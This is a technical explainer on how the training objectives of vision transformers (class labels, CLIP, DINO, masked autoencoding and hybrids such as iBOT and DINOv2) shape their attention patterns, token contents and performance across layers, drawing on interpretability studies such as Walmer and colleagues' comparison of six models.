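# How the training objective shapes the inside of a vision transformer: class labels, CLIP, DINO and masked autoencoding

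## The network and the four training objectives

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and processes all the vectors together in a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that this design, with almost nothing specific to images, can match the best convolutional networks (an older kind that slides small filters across the image) if the training set is large enough. The network in that paper learned to name the class of object in a photograph. Other groups have since kept the architecture and changed the task. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, DINO learns to reproduce the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, and a masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in hidden patches.

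Interpretability research examines which patches in such networks exchange information and what each vector represents. Many of its findings come from a single released model but are then repeated as facts about vision transformers in general. Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) complain in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* that researchers at times credit all self-supervised models (models that learn without human labels) with properties that mainly belong to DINO and its relatives. When two networks with the same architecture differ internally, the obvious candidate for the cause is the training objective, meaning the loss that training minimises together with the targets it uses. Following one image through the network, and then identifying which vectors each loss acts on, helps show how the objective could produce such differences.

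### One image through ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size with 16-pixel patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned linear map turns them into a vector of 768 numbers. The two figures happen to match at this model size; ViT-Large uses vectors of 1,024 numbers. The network then adds one extra learned vector, the CLS (short for "classification") token, to the front of the sequence. It corresponds to no patch, and many models take their image-level output from it.

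Attention treats its input as an unordered set, so the network also adds a separate position embedding to the vector at each of the 197 places in the sequence. In the original ViT, these embeddings are learned and begin with no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that neighbouring patches have similar embeddings by the end of training.

The 197 tokens pass through 12 identical-looking blocks, each with its own weights. A block does two things. It first moves information between tokens by self-attention, which 12 attention heads carry out in parallel. Within one head, learned matrices map every token $i$ to a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each of 64 numbers, and the head computes

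$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m=1}^{197} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{197} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ determine the weight $A_{ij}$, the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. The value $v_j$ is the content that token $j$ contributes, and the output $o_i$ is the weighted average of these values. Another learned matrix combines the outputs of the 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers. With 12 blocks of 12 heads, the network has 144 heads, each of which produces a 197 by 197 table of weights for every image. The "attention maps" in the literature are rows of these tables, most often the CLS row, overlaid on the image.

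The second half of a block is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network that processes each token on its own. Both halves add their result to the token's vector instead of replacing it:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')),$$

where $z$ is the set of token vectors entering the block and LN, layer normalisation, rescales each vector to a standard size. Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The engineering reason for it is older than the ViT. As Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, explain, a layer with such a shortcut has to learn only the change to its input, and the training signal reaches early layers undiminished.

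The residual stream complicates interpretability because each patch token starts as a description of its own 16 by 16 pixels, but every block can write other information into the same 768 numbers, such as the patch's position, its surroundings or the content of the whole image. The architecture doesn't require a token to keep describing its patch. If it still does so at block 12, that is because training made this useful, or at least harmless.

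### Class labels and captions

In supervised training a small classification head takes the final CLS vector and computes a score $s_c$ for each of $C$ classes. The loss for an image whose true class is $t$ is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} \exp(s_c)} ,$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. ImageNet-1K, the standard benchmark, has about 1,000 classes and 1.3 million photographs; its superset ImageNet-21K has 21,000 classes and 14 million.

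The loss here is computed only from the CLS token, so it trains the patch tokens indirectly, through what the CLS token takes from them by attention. In the twelfth and last block, the CLS token still uses the patch tokens' keys and values, but the loss does not depend on their final output vectors. Any object boundaries found in those vectors are therefore a by-product of training. The same is true of any loss that uses only the CLS token.

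Two photographs of beagles have the same target class whatever the pose, the lighting or the number of dogs, so the network can discard all of that information without increasing its loss. It has to keep what separates a beagle from thousands of alternatives, which may include the background if the background predicts the class.

CLIP replaces the fixed list of classes with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder and trains both on 400 million images with their captions. Take a batch of $N$ pairs. The image encoder turns image $i$ into a vector $u_i$ of length 1 and the text encoder turns caption $i$ into a vector $w_i$ of length 1, so that the product $u_i \cdot w_j$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss, which *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization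 for Performance Estimation* (2026) sets out term by term, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot w_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot w_j/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(w_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(w_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all $N$, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$, which is why the loss is called symmetric. The temperature $\tau$, which CLIP learns along with the weights, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close wrong matches from distant ones. Formally, this is still classification, with the other captions in the batch as the wrong classes. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained the OpenCLIP models, open counterparts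 of OpenAI's CLIP models, in batches of 86,000 to 88,000 image-caption pairs.

CLIP's image vector again comes from the CLS token, so the objective trains the patch tokens only indirectly, as it does with class labels. But the target now comes from a caption, which can mention a colour, an action, a place or a style of drawing, and all of these become worth keeping. Captions seldom describe where the dog sits in the frame or the texture of the grass. Scardecchia (2025) argues in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* that this is a general limitation of text supervision, because language can only approximate the visual and spatial structure of an image.

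### DINO

DINO trains on images alone, without labels or text. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) train a student network to match the output of a teacher network with the same architecture when the two receive different views of the same image. The procedure crops two global views of 224 × 224 pixels, which cover a large part of the image, and several local views of 96 × 96 pixels, which cover small parts. It then randomly changes their colours, blurs them or inverts their bright tones. The student processes all the views and the teacher only the global ones.

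Each network ends in a projection head on the CLS token that gives $K$ scores. Nobody assigns a meaning to these $K$ outputs; training has to find one. Write $g_t(x)$ and $g_s(x)$ for the teacher's and the student's scores on view $x$. A softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$P_t(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t(x)-c}{\tau_t}\right), \qquad P_s(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_s(x)}{\tau_s}\right),$$

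and the loss is the cross-entropy between them, summed over pairs of views:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_{x\in\{x_1,x_2\}}\;\sum_{\substack{x'\in V\\ x'\neq x}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t(x)_k \,\log P_s(x')_k .$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the global views and $V$ is the set of all views. The two networks could make this loss small by giving the same output for every image, a failure known as collapse. The two remaining symbols, $c$ and $\tau$, are there to prevent it. The centre $c$ is a running average of the teacher's scores over past batches. Subtracting it stops any one output from dominating, but used alone it drives the probabilities towards uniformity. Sharpening counteracts this by setting the teacher's temperature $\tau_t$ (0.04, rising to 0.07 early in training) lower than the student's $\tau_s$ (0.1), which makes the target more peaked. Caron and colleagues found that the two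 together are enough to prevent collapse.

The teacher receives no gradient. After each step its weights $\theta_t$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta_s$,

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_s ,$$

with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1. This slowness matters. When the experimenters simply copied the student into the teacher, training failed to converge, whereas the averaged teacher outperformed the student throughout training and so always offered a better target.

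A local view of 96 × 96 pixels contains only 36 patches. From these, the student has to produce the distribution that the teacher computed from 196 patches of a larger region. The student's view might contain only a dog's ear, for example, while the teacher's contains the whole dog. The loss therefore penalises dependence on the exact crop, scale and colour cast. Training retains features that a part shares with the whole and that differ enough between images to spread them over the $K$ outputs.

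A contrastive loss pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. DINO has no other pairs, so it is not strictly contrastive, although much of the literature calls it that. Caron and colleagues themselves say that their framework has no contrastive loss. Yu and colleagues use the label for DINO anyway, explaining in a footnote that they include methods without an explicit push. MoCo v3, which often appears alongside DINO in comparisons, is strictly contrastive because it pulls two augmented views of an image together and pushes them away from the other images in the batch. "Joint-embedding methods" is a safer name for the two together.

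### Masked autoencoding

MAE is the odd one out, because its loss acts on places in the image. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, remove a random 75% of the patches. For ViT-B/16 that leaves 49 visible patches, and the encoder, an ordinary ViT, processes these alone. A second, smaller transformer, the decoder, then receives the 49 encoded tokens together with 147 copies of a learned "mask token", each with the position embedding of a missing patch, and predicts the missing pixels. If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the 768 true colour values of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the predicted ones, the loss is

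$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\frac{1}{768}\,\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2 .$$

In a variant that gave better representations, the target is the patch's pixels after subtraction of their mean and division by their standard deviation.

MAE computes its error on the decoder's outputs for hidden patches, and the gradient flows back to every visible patch token in the encoder. The CLS token has no target, so MAE is nearly the reverse of the other three objectives in where the training signal enters the encoder. Kaiming He and colleagues append a dummy token only because later classifiers expect one, and they report that the method works about as well without it.

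Masked autoencoding also differs from the other objectives in the information it requires. To fill a gap, the network needs colour, brightness, texture, edge direction and, above all, exact position. It also needs some grasp of what the object is, because with three quarters of the picture hidden, it cannot just extend lines from neighbouring patches. Squared error gives little reward for unpredictable detail, because the best guess under uncertainty is the average of the possibilities, which looks blurred. The loss also does not reward redrawing the visible patches, and their reconstructions are worse than those of the hidden ones.

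In the same paper, MAE needed little more than random cropping, and colour jitter lowered its accuracy slightly. Contrastive and related methods depend on such distortions. With cropping alone, BYOL and SimCLR lost 13 and 28 percentage points of accuracy. In these methods, the distortions define what the network should ignore. In MAE, the input and the target come from the same distorted image, so ignoring the distortion doesn't help the network.

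The depth of MAE's decoder partly determines what the encoder's final layer looks like, even though the decoder is discarded after training. This matters when comparing layers across models. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's frozen output to test what can be read from it. On ImageNet, a linear probe on MAE's ViT-L encoder reached 65.5% with a one-block decoder and 73.5% with eight blocks. After fine-tuning of the whole network, the two were practically equal (84.8% and 84.9%). He et al. reason that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, and that a deep decoder takes this work off the encoder.

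Two methods related to MAE, BEiT and SimMIM, also appear often in the literature. BEiT predicts a discrete code for each hidden patch, taken from a separately trained image tokeniser, instead of pixels. SimMIM predicts raw pixels like MAE, but it passes mask tokens through the encoder and uses a single linear layer as its decoder. When He and colleagues put mask tokens into MAE's encoder, linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6%.

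### The hybrids

iBOT joins the two ideas. It keeps DINO's loss on the CLS token and adds a loss on hidden patches whose targets come from the teacher. As *DecoDINO* (2025) describes the scheme, the student receives an image with some patches masked, the teacher receives the same patches unmasked, and both produce a distribution for each patch. For the set $M$ of masked patches the extra term is

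$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t^{\,i}(k)\,\log P_s^{\,i}(k),$$

where $P_t^{\,i}$ and $P_s^{\,i}$ are the teacher's and the student's distributions at patch $i$. The final-layer patch tokens now have a target of their own, which they lack in DINO. Exact pixel values can go; what has to stay is whatever the teacher's output says about that place, and the teacher had the surrounding image to draw on.

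DINOv2 builds on iBOT, and its name misleads people into treating it as DINO with more data. *DINOv2* (2023) combines the DINO and iBOT losses and ends training with a short phase at high resolution. It also replaces the running-average centre with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which, as *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (2025) points out, draws on the features of all images in the batch. And it adds a regulariser called KoLeo,

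$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log d_i ,$$

where $n$ is the number of images in the batch and $d_i$ the distance from image $i$'s feature vector to its nearest neighbour. This term grows when two images lie close together. DINOv2 thus does push images apart, which DINO never does. The smaller released versions, Scardecchia notes, are distilled from a larger one, so that their teacher was a finished network and not an average of themselves. The patches measure 14 pixels, which makes 256 of them in a 224-pixel image.

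DINOv3 scales the recipe up again and adds "Gram anchoring", a term meant to keep patch features smooth over long training.

### The released models, and why they are hard to compare

Most interpretability papers use existing pretrained models. The data and position encodings below are those that Yu and colleagues list for their benchmark.

| Model | Objective | Where the loss acts | Training data | Position encoding |
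|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | class labels | CLS | ImageNet-21K (14 million images) | learned, absolute |
| OpenCLIP | image-text contrastive | CLS | LAION-2B (2.32 billion pairs) | learned, absolute |
| MoCo v3 | contrastive, two views | CLS | ImageNet-1K (1.3 million images) | sine-cosine |
| DINO | self-distillation | CLS | ImageNet-1K | learned, absolute |
| MAE | masked pixels | hidden patches, via the decoder | ImageNet-1K | sine-cosine |
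| iBOT | self-distillation and masked patches | CLS and masked patches | ImageNet-1K | learned, absolute |
| DINOv2 | as iBOT, with changes | CLS and masked patches | LVD-142M (142 million images) | learned, absolute |
| DINOv3 | as DINOv2, with Gram anchoring | CLS and masked patches | LVD-1689M (1.7 billion images) | axial RoPE |

Sine-cosine encodings use fixed wave patterns instead of learned vectors. RoPE, or rotary position embedding, rotates queries and keys by an angle based on the patch's row and column, so attention weights depend on the offset between two patches. One version of DINOv2 adds registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch.

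The models in the table differ in more than their training objectives, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the objective. If patch tokens in DINOv2 separate objects better than those in MAE, the cause may be the objective, but it may equally be the hundred times more training images, the smaller patches, the regulariser or the distillation from a larger network. OpenCLIP was trained on almost 1,800 times as many images as DINO. DINO's training also distorts the colours of images, while the original CLIP recipe uses only random cropping as augmentation. If DINO turns out to be less sensitive to colour than CLIP, the reason may therefore be these distortions rather than self-distillation.

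A comparison by Cherti and colleagues gives direct evidence that data alone can make a large difference. Their OpenCLIP models share the objective, the architectures and most of the training recipe with OpenAI's. The two ViT-L/14 models were about equally good at classifying ImageNet images without further training (75.2% for OpenCLIP, 75.5% for OpenAI's), but OpenCLIP scored 71.1% against 61.1% at finding the right image for a caption on the COCO dataset. Longer training can hardly explain all of this, because OpenAI's models also improve faster at classification, and OpenCLIP's at retrieval, when performance is plotted against total compute. Changing the batch size in control runs moved results by half a point at most. Cherti and colleagues hypothesize that the training data are responsible. They measured performance, not attention patterns or token contents, but it would be surprising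 if the insides of the two models were the same.

Some pairs in the table are much better matched than others. MAE and MoCo v3 share their data and their type of position encoding. DINO and iBOT also share both and differ mainly in iBOT's masked-patch loss, so comparing them shows the effect of the objective more clearly than any comparison involving CLIP or DINOv2. Training schedules complicate even these comparisons. For their ViT-L models, He and colleagues count 1,600 passes through ImageNet for MAE and 300 for MoCo v3. But MAE's encoder processes a quarter of the patches on each pass, while MoCo v3's processes two full views, so the totals are equivalent to 400 complete passes for MAE and 600 for MoCo v3.

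## Side-by-side inspection of six released models

In the 2021 DINO paper, Caron and colleagues laid the CLS token's attention weights from the last block over the photograph, one head at a time. The patches with the most attention followed the outlines of objects, an observation that later comparisons of ViT internals keep returning to. Different heads attended to different objects, including a small flag in one scene and half-hidden bushes in another, although the network was trained without labels or outlines. In a ViT trained on class labels, the same maps followed objects poorly in cluttered scenes.

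To put a number on this, they turned the maps into masks. The procedure sorts the patches by their share of a head's CLS attention, starting with the largest, keeps them until the shares add up to 60% of the total, and treats the kept patches as the object. The score is the Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union (IoU), between this mask $M$ and a hand-drawn mask $G$:

$$J(M,G) = \frac{|M\cap G|}{|M\cup G|} .$$

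On the validation images of PASCAL VOC12, a standard segmentation dataset, the best attention head of DINO's ViT-S/16 scored 45.9 out of 100, and the best head of a supervised ViT-S/16 scored 27.3. Even a random mask can score well above zero, because a mask that covers much of the image overlaps with any object. If an object fills 30% of the image, a random 60% of the patches scores 25. Caron and colleagues measured 22.0 for a network with random weights, so the supervised model's last-layer attention scored only about five points higher than an untrained network's. With 8-pixel patches, the supervised model's lead over random weights shrank to two points (23.7 against 21.8), while DINO scored 44.7.

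The masks are not specific to self-distillation. In an appendix to the same paper, three other joint-embedding methods scored slightly higher than DINO (MoCo-v2 46.3, SwAV 46.8 and BYOL 47.8), and DINO without its small local crops still scored 45.1. As Scardecchia points out, the supervised model was trained on the same data, so the data doesn't explain its low score. But the comparison included no masked autoencoder and covered only the last layer.

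### Where the CLS token attends

In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) inspected every layer of six released ViT-B/16 models: a supervised one, OpenAI's CLIP, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT. Most of the analysis uses the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of 50 classes. They did not train the models themselves, so the models differ in data and recipe as well as in objective. The supervised model was trained on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet-1K, and it was the only one to use the ImageNet-1K labels. The four self-supervised models, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT, were trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

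Walmer and colleagues averaged the CLS token's attention map over all 5,000 images for each of a model's 144 heads. The models begin to differ in the middle layers. In DINO and MoCo v3, the late maps are blobs in the centre of the frame. Walmer and colleagues attribute this to photographers' tendency to put their subject in the middle, so that a head that follows the object in each picture produces a central blob on average. The average alone cannot establish this, because a head that attended to the centre regardless of content would produce the same blob. The maps for individual images are better evidence, because in them the attention of DINO and MoCo v3 tends to line up with the main object.

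MAE and BEiT have more varied attention maps in their late layers. Their heads cover more of the image, probably because both models are trained to fill in gaps anywhere in it.

In the supervised model and CLIP, attention from the middle layers on concentrates on a few isolated patches with no visible relation to the scene. The same patches recur across heads and layers, and both the CLS token and the patch tokens attend to them. Walmer and colleagues named these "sparse repeating patterns". The positions vary with the input, but some remain visible in an average over 5,000 images, so certain positions must attract this attention more often than others. Walmer and colleagues hypothesized that these layers no longer parse the scene and instead compute the final decision. A later explanation attributes such patterns to high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually large vectors that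 carry little information about their own patch.

The CLS tokens of both models become much better at separating classes in exactly the layers where these patterns appear. Whatever their cause, the patterns therefore do not mean that processing breaks down halfway through the networks, as the attention maps alone would suggest.

It's less clear that labels and captions cause the patterns. The two models with explicit supervision also had by far the most training images, so the comparison can't separate the two factors. The version of CLIP with 32-pixel patches, which divides an image into 49 patches instead of 196, also mostly has centred blobs like DINO's, even though it was trained with captions. Supervised models with 32-pixel patches still show the patterns, but less strongly. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the patterns may be a sign of overfitting in the models with more tokens,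 but they did not test this.

### How far attention reaches, and whether it finds the object

Attention distance summarises how local a head is. If $p_i$ is the position of patch $i$ on a grid scaled to a 1 by 1 square, and $N$ the number of patches, a head's distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert .$$

A head in which every patch attends only to itself scores 0. Attention spread evenly over the whole image scores about 0.52, the average distance between two random points in a unit square.

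All six models begin with many long-range heads and become more local around layers 3 to 6. The average attention distance then rises again in the supervised model, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3, whose last layers have only long-range heads. It stays lower in MAE and BEiT, whose late layers keep a mixture of short-range and long-range heads. The early pattern contradicts a 2021 account by Raghu and colleagues, who found local and global heads mixed in the early layers of supervised ViTs and only global heads later, with no dip in between.

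The difference between MAE and MoCo v3 is the strongest evidence here, because their data and position encodings match. It is also consistent with their losses. MAE predicts the pixels of hidden patches, which depends heavily on neighbouring patches, while MoCo v3 trains a single vector for the whole image, which has to collect information from everywhere. However, the measure describes behaviour only coarsely. It groups DINO with the supervised model, although DINO's late heads follow objects and the supervised model's late heads attend to seemingly arbitrary patches.

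Walmer and colleagues then applied the 60% mask test to every layer and reported the best head in each. They used object outlines from PartImageNet, a dataset of images with labelled object parts. The overlap stops improving at around layers 3 to 6 in all six models. In the supervised model and CLIP, it then drops near the middle of the network, where the sparse repeating patterns begin. MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT reach scores comparable to DINO's. The 2021 result should therefore be stated more narrowly. Supervised ViTs do develop heads that separate object from background, and in the early and middle layers these are comparable to the self-supervised ones. However, such heads persist to the last layer only in DINO and the other self-supervised models.

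These results come from each model's best head, so they look better than a typical attention map would. Walmer and colleagues also displayed the first head of the final layer for each model, with no selection. BEiT's maps from that head correlate poorly with the objects, even though its best heads score well. The test also counts any overlap with the foreground, so a head that merged two neighbouring dogs into one region would still get a full score. It also does not show that the rest of the network uses the separation of foreground from background.

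### Offset local heads

An ordinary average hides most of what patch tokens do, because each patch has its neighbours in a different place. Walmer and colleagues therefore shifted every patch token's attention map so that the token itself lay at the centre, and only then averaged over tokens and images. For a displacement $\Delta$ of so many rows and columns, the result is the average attention that a patch gives to whatever lies at $\Delta$ from it:

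$$\bar{A}(\Delta) = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{images},\, i}\; A_{i,\,i+\Delta} .$$

These aligned maps show several kinds of local head. Some attend almost entirely to the current patch, some to a round neighbourhood around it, and some to a strip along its row or column. The most surprising ones attend to a spot at a fixed offset from the current patch, such as one patch up or one patch to the left. The authors call these offset local attention heads and knew of no earlier work that had drawn attention to them. All six models have them. In the supervised model, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3, they typically occur only in the first three to six layers, while MAE and BEiT also have them in deeper layers.

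Walmer and colleagues go further and call offset heads "absolutely necessary". They argue from a comparison with convolutional networks, where a filter has a separate weight for each position in its window and so can respond to an eye directly above a nose but not to the reverse arrangement. A ViT has no such mechanism built in. A head that attends to a symmetrical neighbourhood can detect that an eye and a nose are close together, but not which is above the other. An offset head can distinguish the two arrangements because it always copies content from the same side.

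Finding offset heads in every model doesn't prove that a ViT needs them. Gradient descent may find them easily and early because neighbouring patches are informative in any photograph and all of these models receive position information. A ViT could also compare positions without offset heads. Each patch token carries its row and column, so a head that attends broadly could copy "eye, row 5" and "nose, row 6" into one token, where the MLP could compare the rows. One way to test necessity would be to disable all the offset heads in a trained network and compare the damage with that from disabling the same number of other local heads. Training a network that cannot form offset heads would be a better test.

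In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied three classifiers with learned position embeddings and isolated the roughly 20 features in an early layer that encode a patch's row and column. Swapping these features between patches of the same image, with the pixels unchanged, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points more than swapping them with the patch at the same position in another image. Spatial arrangement therefore matters a great deal for classification, as Walmer and colleagues assumed.

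Single heads look much more dispensable. In classifiers with rotary encodings, Mannes and colleagues removed the position signal from one head at a time across the last six blocks. Even for the head that contributed most to restoring lost position information, the removal caused a drop of only 0.4 to 1.2 points when the rest of the network was intact. The same removal caused a drop of 4.3 to 7.6 points when the first six blocks also had no position signal. This suggests that other components normally compensate for a missing head. The evidence is indirect because Mannes and colleagues didn't select offset heads, which usually occur in earlier blocks than the ones they altered.

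*LookHere* (2024) also describes heads that attend to the area above the current patch, and it cites pruning studies that removed redundant heads with little loss of accuracy. Its design resembles an improvement that Walmer and colleagues had proposed, attention with direction built in. In each layer of a ViT-B, eight of the twelve heads can each attend in only one fixed direction (up, down, left, right or along a diagonal), and the other four are unrestricted. If this design works well, directional attention is useful, but learned offset heads may be only one of several ways to get it.

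The heads appear in models trained with six quite different losses, so they probably depend more on the architecture and the statistics of photographs than on any one loss. The objective does seem to influence how deep into the network they persist.

### What the tokens contain

Attention maps describe where information comes from. To find out what the resulting vectors represent, Walmer and colleagues grouped them by k-means clustering and compared the groups with human labels. Their main measure is purity. Each cluster takes the label that is most common in it, and purity is the share of all items whose label matches that of their cluster:

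$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\max_{c}\,\bigl|\{\text{items of class } c \text{ in cluster } k\}\bigr| .$$

To compare how the models represent whole images, they grouped the CLS vectors of the 5,000 photographs into 50 clusters. In the last layer, the supervised model had the highest cluster purity, followed by CLIP, with DINO and MoCo v3 close behind. MAE and BEiT had the lowest purity but were still above chance, even though MAE's training sets no target for its CLS token. When the models' outputs were compared by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs, MAE's CLS token was as close to those of DINO and MoCo v3 as to BEiT's.

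DINO and MoCo v3 separate the classes earlier in the network, but the supervised model and CLIP separate them better near the end. In the supervised model, the average of the patch tokens separates the classes at an earlier layer than the CLS token does. The patch tokens seem to gather class information first, and the CLS token then collects it from them.

For objects and parts, the procedure averaged the patch tokens inside each hand-drawn mask and clustered the averages. On objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the supervised model and CLIP led by a wide margin, DINO and MoCo v3 followed, and MAE and BEiT were far behind. On parts, such as an animal's head or a car's wheel, the supervised model was still best, but DINO and MoCo v3 came very close to it and passed CLIP. MAE and BEiT were still last, but by a smaller margin. Because human annotators drew the masks, this test measures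 whether patch tokens identify an object that has already been outlined, not whether they separate it from its surroundings.

Object and part purity peaks around layers 9 to 11, or earlier in BEiT, and then falls. The drop makes sense for models whose loss ignores the final patch vectors. In BEiT, purity falls because the model has no separate decoder, so its last blocks have to turn the representation back into predictions about individual patches.

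### Performance on tasks, and the layer that does best

Walmer and colleagues also ran four tasks on the frozen networks with no further training. ImageNet classification labels each test image by a vote of its 20 nearest neighbours (k-NN) among the training images. Retrieval looks for photographs of the same Oxford landmark. Video segmentation on DAVIS carries an object's outline from the first frame of a clip to later frames by matching patch tokens. Keypoint matching on SPair-71k matches a marked point in one image, such as a bird's beak, to the most similar patch token in another image of the same kind of object. A match counts as correct if its distance from the true point is within a tenth of the image's longer side. The number in brackets is the layer with the best result.

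| Task | Supervised | DINO | CLIP | MoCo v3 | MAE | BEiT | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet k-NN (%) | 83.79 (12) | 76.06 (12) | 75.75 (12) | 71.59 (12) | 45.19 (12) | 26.84 (8) | 0.10 |
| Landmark retrieval | 0.45 (12) | 0.37 (12) | 0.40 (12) | 0.31 (12) | 0.15 (10) | 0.14 (8) | 0.02 |
| Video segmentation | 0.59 (8) | 0.60 (12) | 0.60 (9) | 0.61 (11) | 0.54 (12) | 0.58 (9) | 0.06 |
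| Keypoint matching (%) | 28.56 (9) | 28.28 (9) | 30.70 (8) | 25.85 (9) | 22.74 (11) | 24.11 (8) | 1.32 |

The objective makes a very large difference on the two tasks that use the CLS token and a modest one on the two that use patch tokens. The ranking also changes: CLIP is best at keypoints, and BEiT, which does very poorly at classification, nearly matches the leaders at video segmentation. The supervised model's lead on ImageNet should count for less, because it was the only model already trained on those labels. The keypoint test uses only 20 image pairs from each of 18 categories, so a gap of a point or less means little.

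Models perform best at different layers, so comparing their final outputs can mislead. CLIP matches keypoints best at layer 8 and MAE at layer 11. A comparison at layer 12 would measure CLIP four layers past its peak and MAE only one, so part of any apparent difference in feature quality would come from the choice of layer.

MAE's low classification score also depends on how it is measured. In the results Scardecchia collects for ViT-B/16 models, fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet nearly removes the differences: MAE and DINO both score 83.6%, BEiT 83.4% and MoCo v3 83.2%. Fine-tuning changes the network, so this doesn't prove that MAE had the class information beforehand. But it does show that the k-NN score measures how directly the class can be read from the frozen vectors, rather than how useful the pretraining was.

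To locate the class information, Walmer and colleagues trained a linear classifier for 20 epochs on either the final CLS token or the average of the final patch tokens (for BEiT, those of layer 8). The CLS token scored higher in the four models whose loss acts on it (73.0% against 37.4% in DINO), and the patch average scored higher in MAE and BEiT. When they added batch normalisation, which puts every dimension of the vectors on a common scale, the score for DINO's patch tokens rose to 68.1%, and MAE's scores rose to 59.3% for the CLS token and 59.9% for the patches. The same type of token still scored higher, but the size of the gap changed. DINO's patch tokens therefore contained most of the class information that the plain probe had missed, but on a scale that the plain classifier handled badly.

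### From six models to twenty

The appendix extends the inspection to 20 released models from the same six families, with sizes from Small to Huge and patches of 8, 14, 16 or 32 pixels. The attention findings mostly hold. Every model has offset local heads, and some of the larger ones also have diagonal offsets. Overlap with objects levels off in the early to middle layers in all of them. Within each family, attention distance follows the same course regardless of model size or patch width. It rises in the late layers of the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo models and is lower in the late layers of the MAE models. This consistency rules out size and patch width as the cause of the pattern, but training data remains a possible cause because the 20 models come from only six recipes.

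Statements about which objective produces better features are less reliable. BEiT was second from last at keypoint matching in the Base size, with 24.1%, but its Large version scored 37.5%, the best of all 20 models. Its part-level purity improved just as sharply. A ranking at one size is evidently a poor guide to what an objective can produce. For video segmentation, patch size matters more than the objective. The six ViT-B/16 models all score between 0.54 and 0.61, but DINO's ViT-B improves from 0.60 to 0.73 when the patches shrink from 16 pixels to 8, and the supervised ViT-B falls from 0.59 to 0.38 when they grow to 32.

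MAE's best k-NN accuracy rises with model size, from 45.2% in the Base model to 60.8% in Large and 63.2% in Huge. The best layer also moves away from the end, from layer 12 of 12 in Base to 20 of 24 in Large and 23 of 32 in Huge. In the larger models, the last layers resemble the first ones again. Walmer and colleagues conclude that these last layers do some of the decoder's work.

### Newer models

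DINOv2's attention is also centred on average. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) averaged the model's attention maps over a whole evaluation dataset and found that most heads concentrate around the middle of the image. Within individual images, the heads still specialise in different content. When the study added loss terms, some heads avoided the centre. The architecture therefore does not impose a central focus, which comes from training and from typical photographs.

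*Objects as Addresses* (2026) applies a stricter test of whether attention separates objects, checking whether a head distinguishes two individuals of the same category, such as two zebras. It covers eight ViT-B models, including DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP (an image-text model like CLIP). The test compares pairs of patches from one animal with pairs that have one patch from each of two animals, matched for distance and direction. The matching is essential because proximity alone sorts 79% of unmatched pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. In all eight models, queries, keys and attention weights separated individuals better than the token vectors did. The best of these measures sorted 62 to 81% of pairs correctly, depending on the model, compared with 55 to 63% for the token vectors.

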